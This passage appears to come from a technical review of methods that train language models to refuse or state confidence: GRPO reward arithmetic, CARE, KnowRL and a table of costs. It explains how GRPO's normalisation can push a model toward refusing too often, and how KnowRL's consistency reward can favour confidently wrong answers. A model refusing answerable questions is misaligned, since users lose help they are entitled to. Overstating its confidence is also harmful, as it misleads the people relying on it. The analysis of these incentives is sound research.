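GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains the sudden drop. Suppose a group has four wrong answers, which earn −1 each, and one refusal. If the refusal earns 0, the average is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the refusal's advantage is 2. If it earns −0.9, the average is −0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so its advantage is still 2. In groups without a correct answer, any refusal reward above −1 therefore encourages refusal equally strongly.

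*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports the opposite, that the refusal reward gives direct and effective control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. The effect may depend on the task, so a developer shouldn't count on having this control.

Terven and colleagues' models responded only slightly to a stricter request in the prompt. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by about two percentage points in the models trained on several values of τ, while the separate selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%.

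Filtering the answers of a model trained to refuse gives only partial control, because the filter cannot recover answers the model declined to give.

### Rewarding confidence across questions

A model can also learn to state a numerical confidence with each answer and let the user set the threshold. The usual reward pushes confidence towards 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) argue in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that this drives the scores to extremes and makes it hard to tell the safest answers from the rest.

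The CARE method pools answers to several questions and ranks them by stated confidence. It then finds the confidence threshold that keeps as many answers as possible without exceeding a chosen error rate, such as 5%. CARE rewards correct answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and the reward grows with distance from the threshold. It also rewards varied confidence scores, because models otherwise tend to repeat round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9.

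Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured the share of questions a model could answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths, this share was 0.8% on maths tests with the usual reward and 42.4% with CARE. After training on HotpotQA, CARE raised the share on other datasets from 12.3% to 23.6%. CARE helped a smaller Gemma model less consistently. After training on HotpotQA, that model's share on other datasets was 7.8% with the usual reward and 5.0% with CARE.

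CARE also beat a separate classifier trained to judge a model's answers, which reached 33.6% on maths, so a separate selector is not always better than training the answering model itself. CARE needs correctness labels for its rewards. The researchers also used the correct answers to the test questions to choose the 5% thresholds. A developer would need labelled questions to set a threshold for real use.

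### A reward without labels

*KnowRL* (2025) describes a reward that needs no correctness labels. The model judges several times whether a task is feasible for it, and the reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. If eight of ten judgements are "feasible", the reward is 0.8.

The reward encourages consistent judgements whether or not they are right, so a model that labelled every task feasible would earn the maximum. Confidently wrong answers are therefore a problem here too, and may be a bigger one, because training rewards the model for becoming more certain.

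### Labels and computation

The methods differ in when they need labels and computation. The TruthRL figure in the table is based on Zhang, Wang and colleagues' settings of five responses per question in each of eight passes through the data.

| Method | Labels | Answers generated per training question | Answers generated per user question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability filter | Only to set the threshold | 0 | 1 |
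| Semantic entropy filter | Only to set the threshold | 0 | 11 |
| Probe filter | Thousands of labelled answers | 1 | 1 |
| R-Tuning | Every training question | 1 | 1 |
| R-Tuning-U | Every training question, as targets | 10 | 1 |
| CoKE | None | 1 | 1 |
| TruthRL | Every training question | 40 | 1 |

For 10,000 questions, TruthRL generates 400,000 responses, which a judge model with 72 billion parameters has to mark. A semantic entropy filter needs no training, but it generates ten extra answers for each user question, so it reaches 400,000 after 40,000 questions. In Terven and colleagues' experiments, each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours and each selector took about 38 minutes, not counting the time to prepare the selector's training answers.

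The strongest argument for label-free refusal data is therefore that the trained model is cheaper to use, since most services could not afford to generate eleven answers to every question. A model trained on refusals also keeps refusing when somebody downloads it and runs it without the developer's filter.
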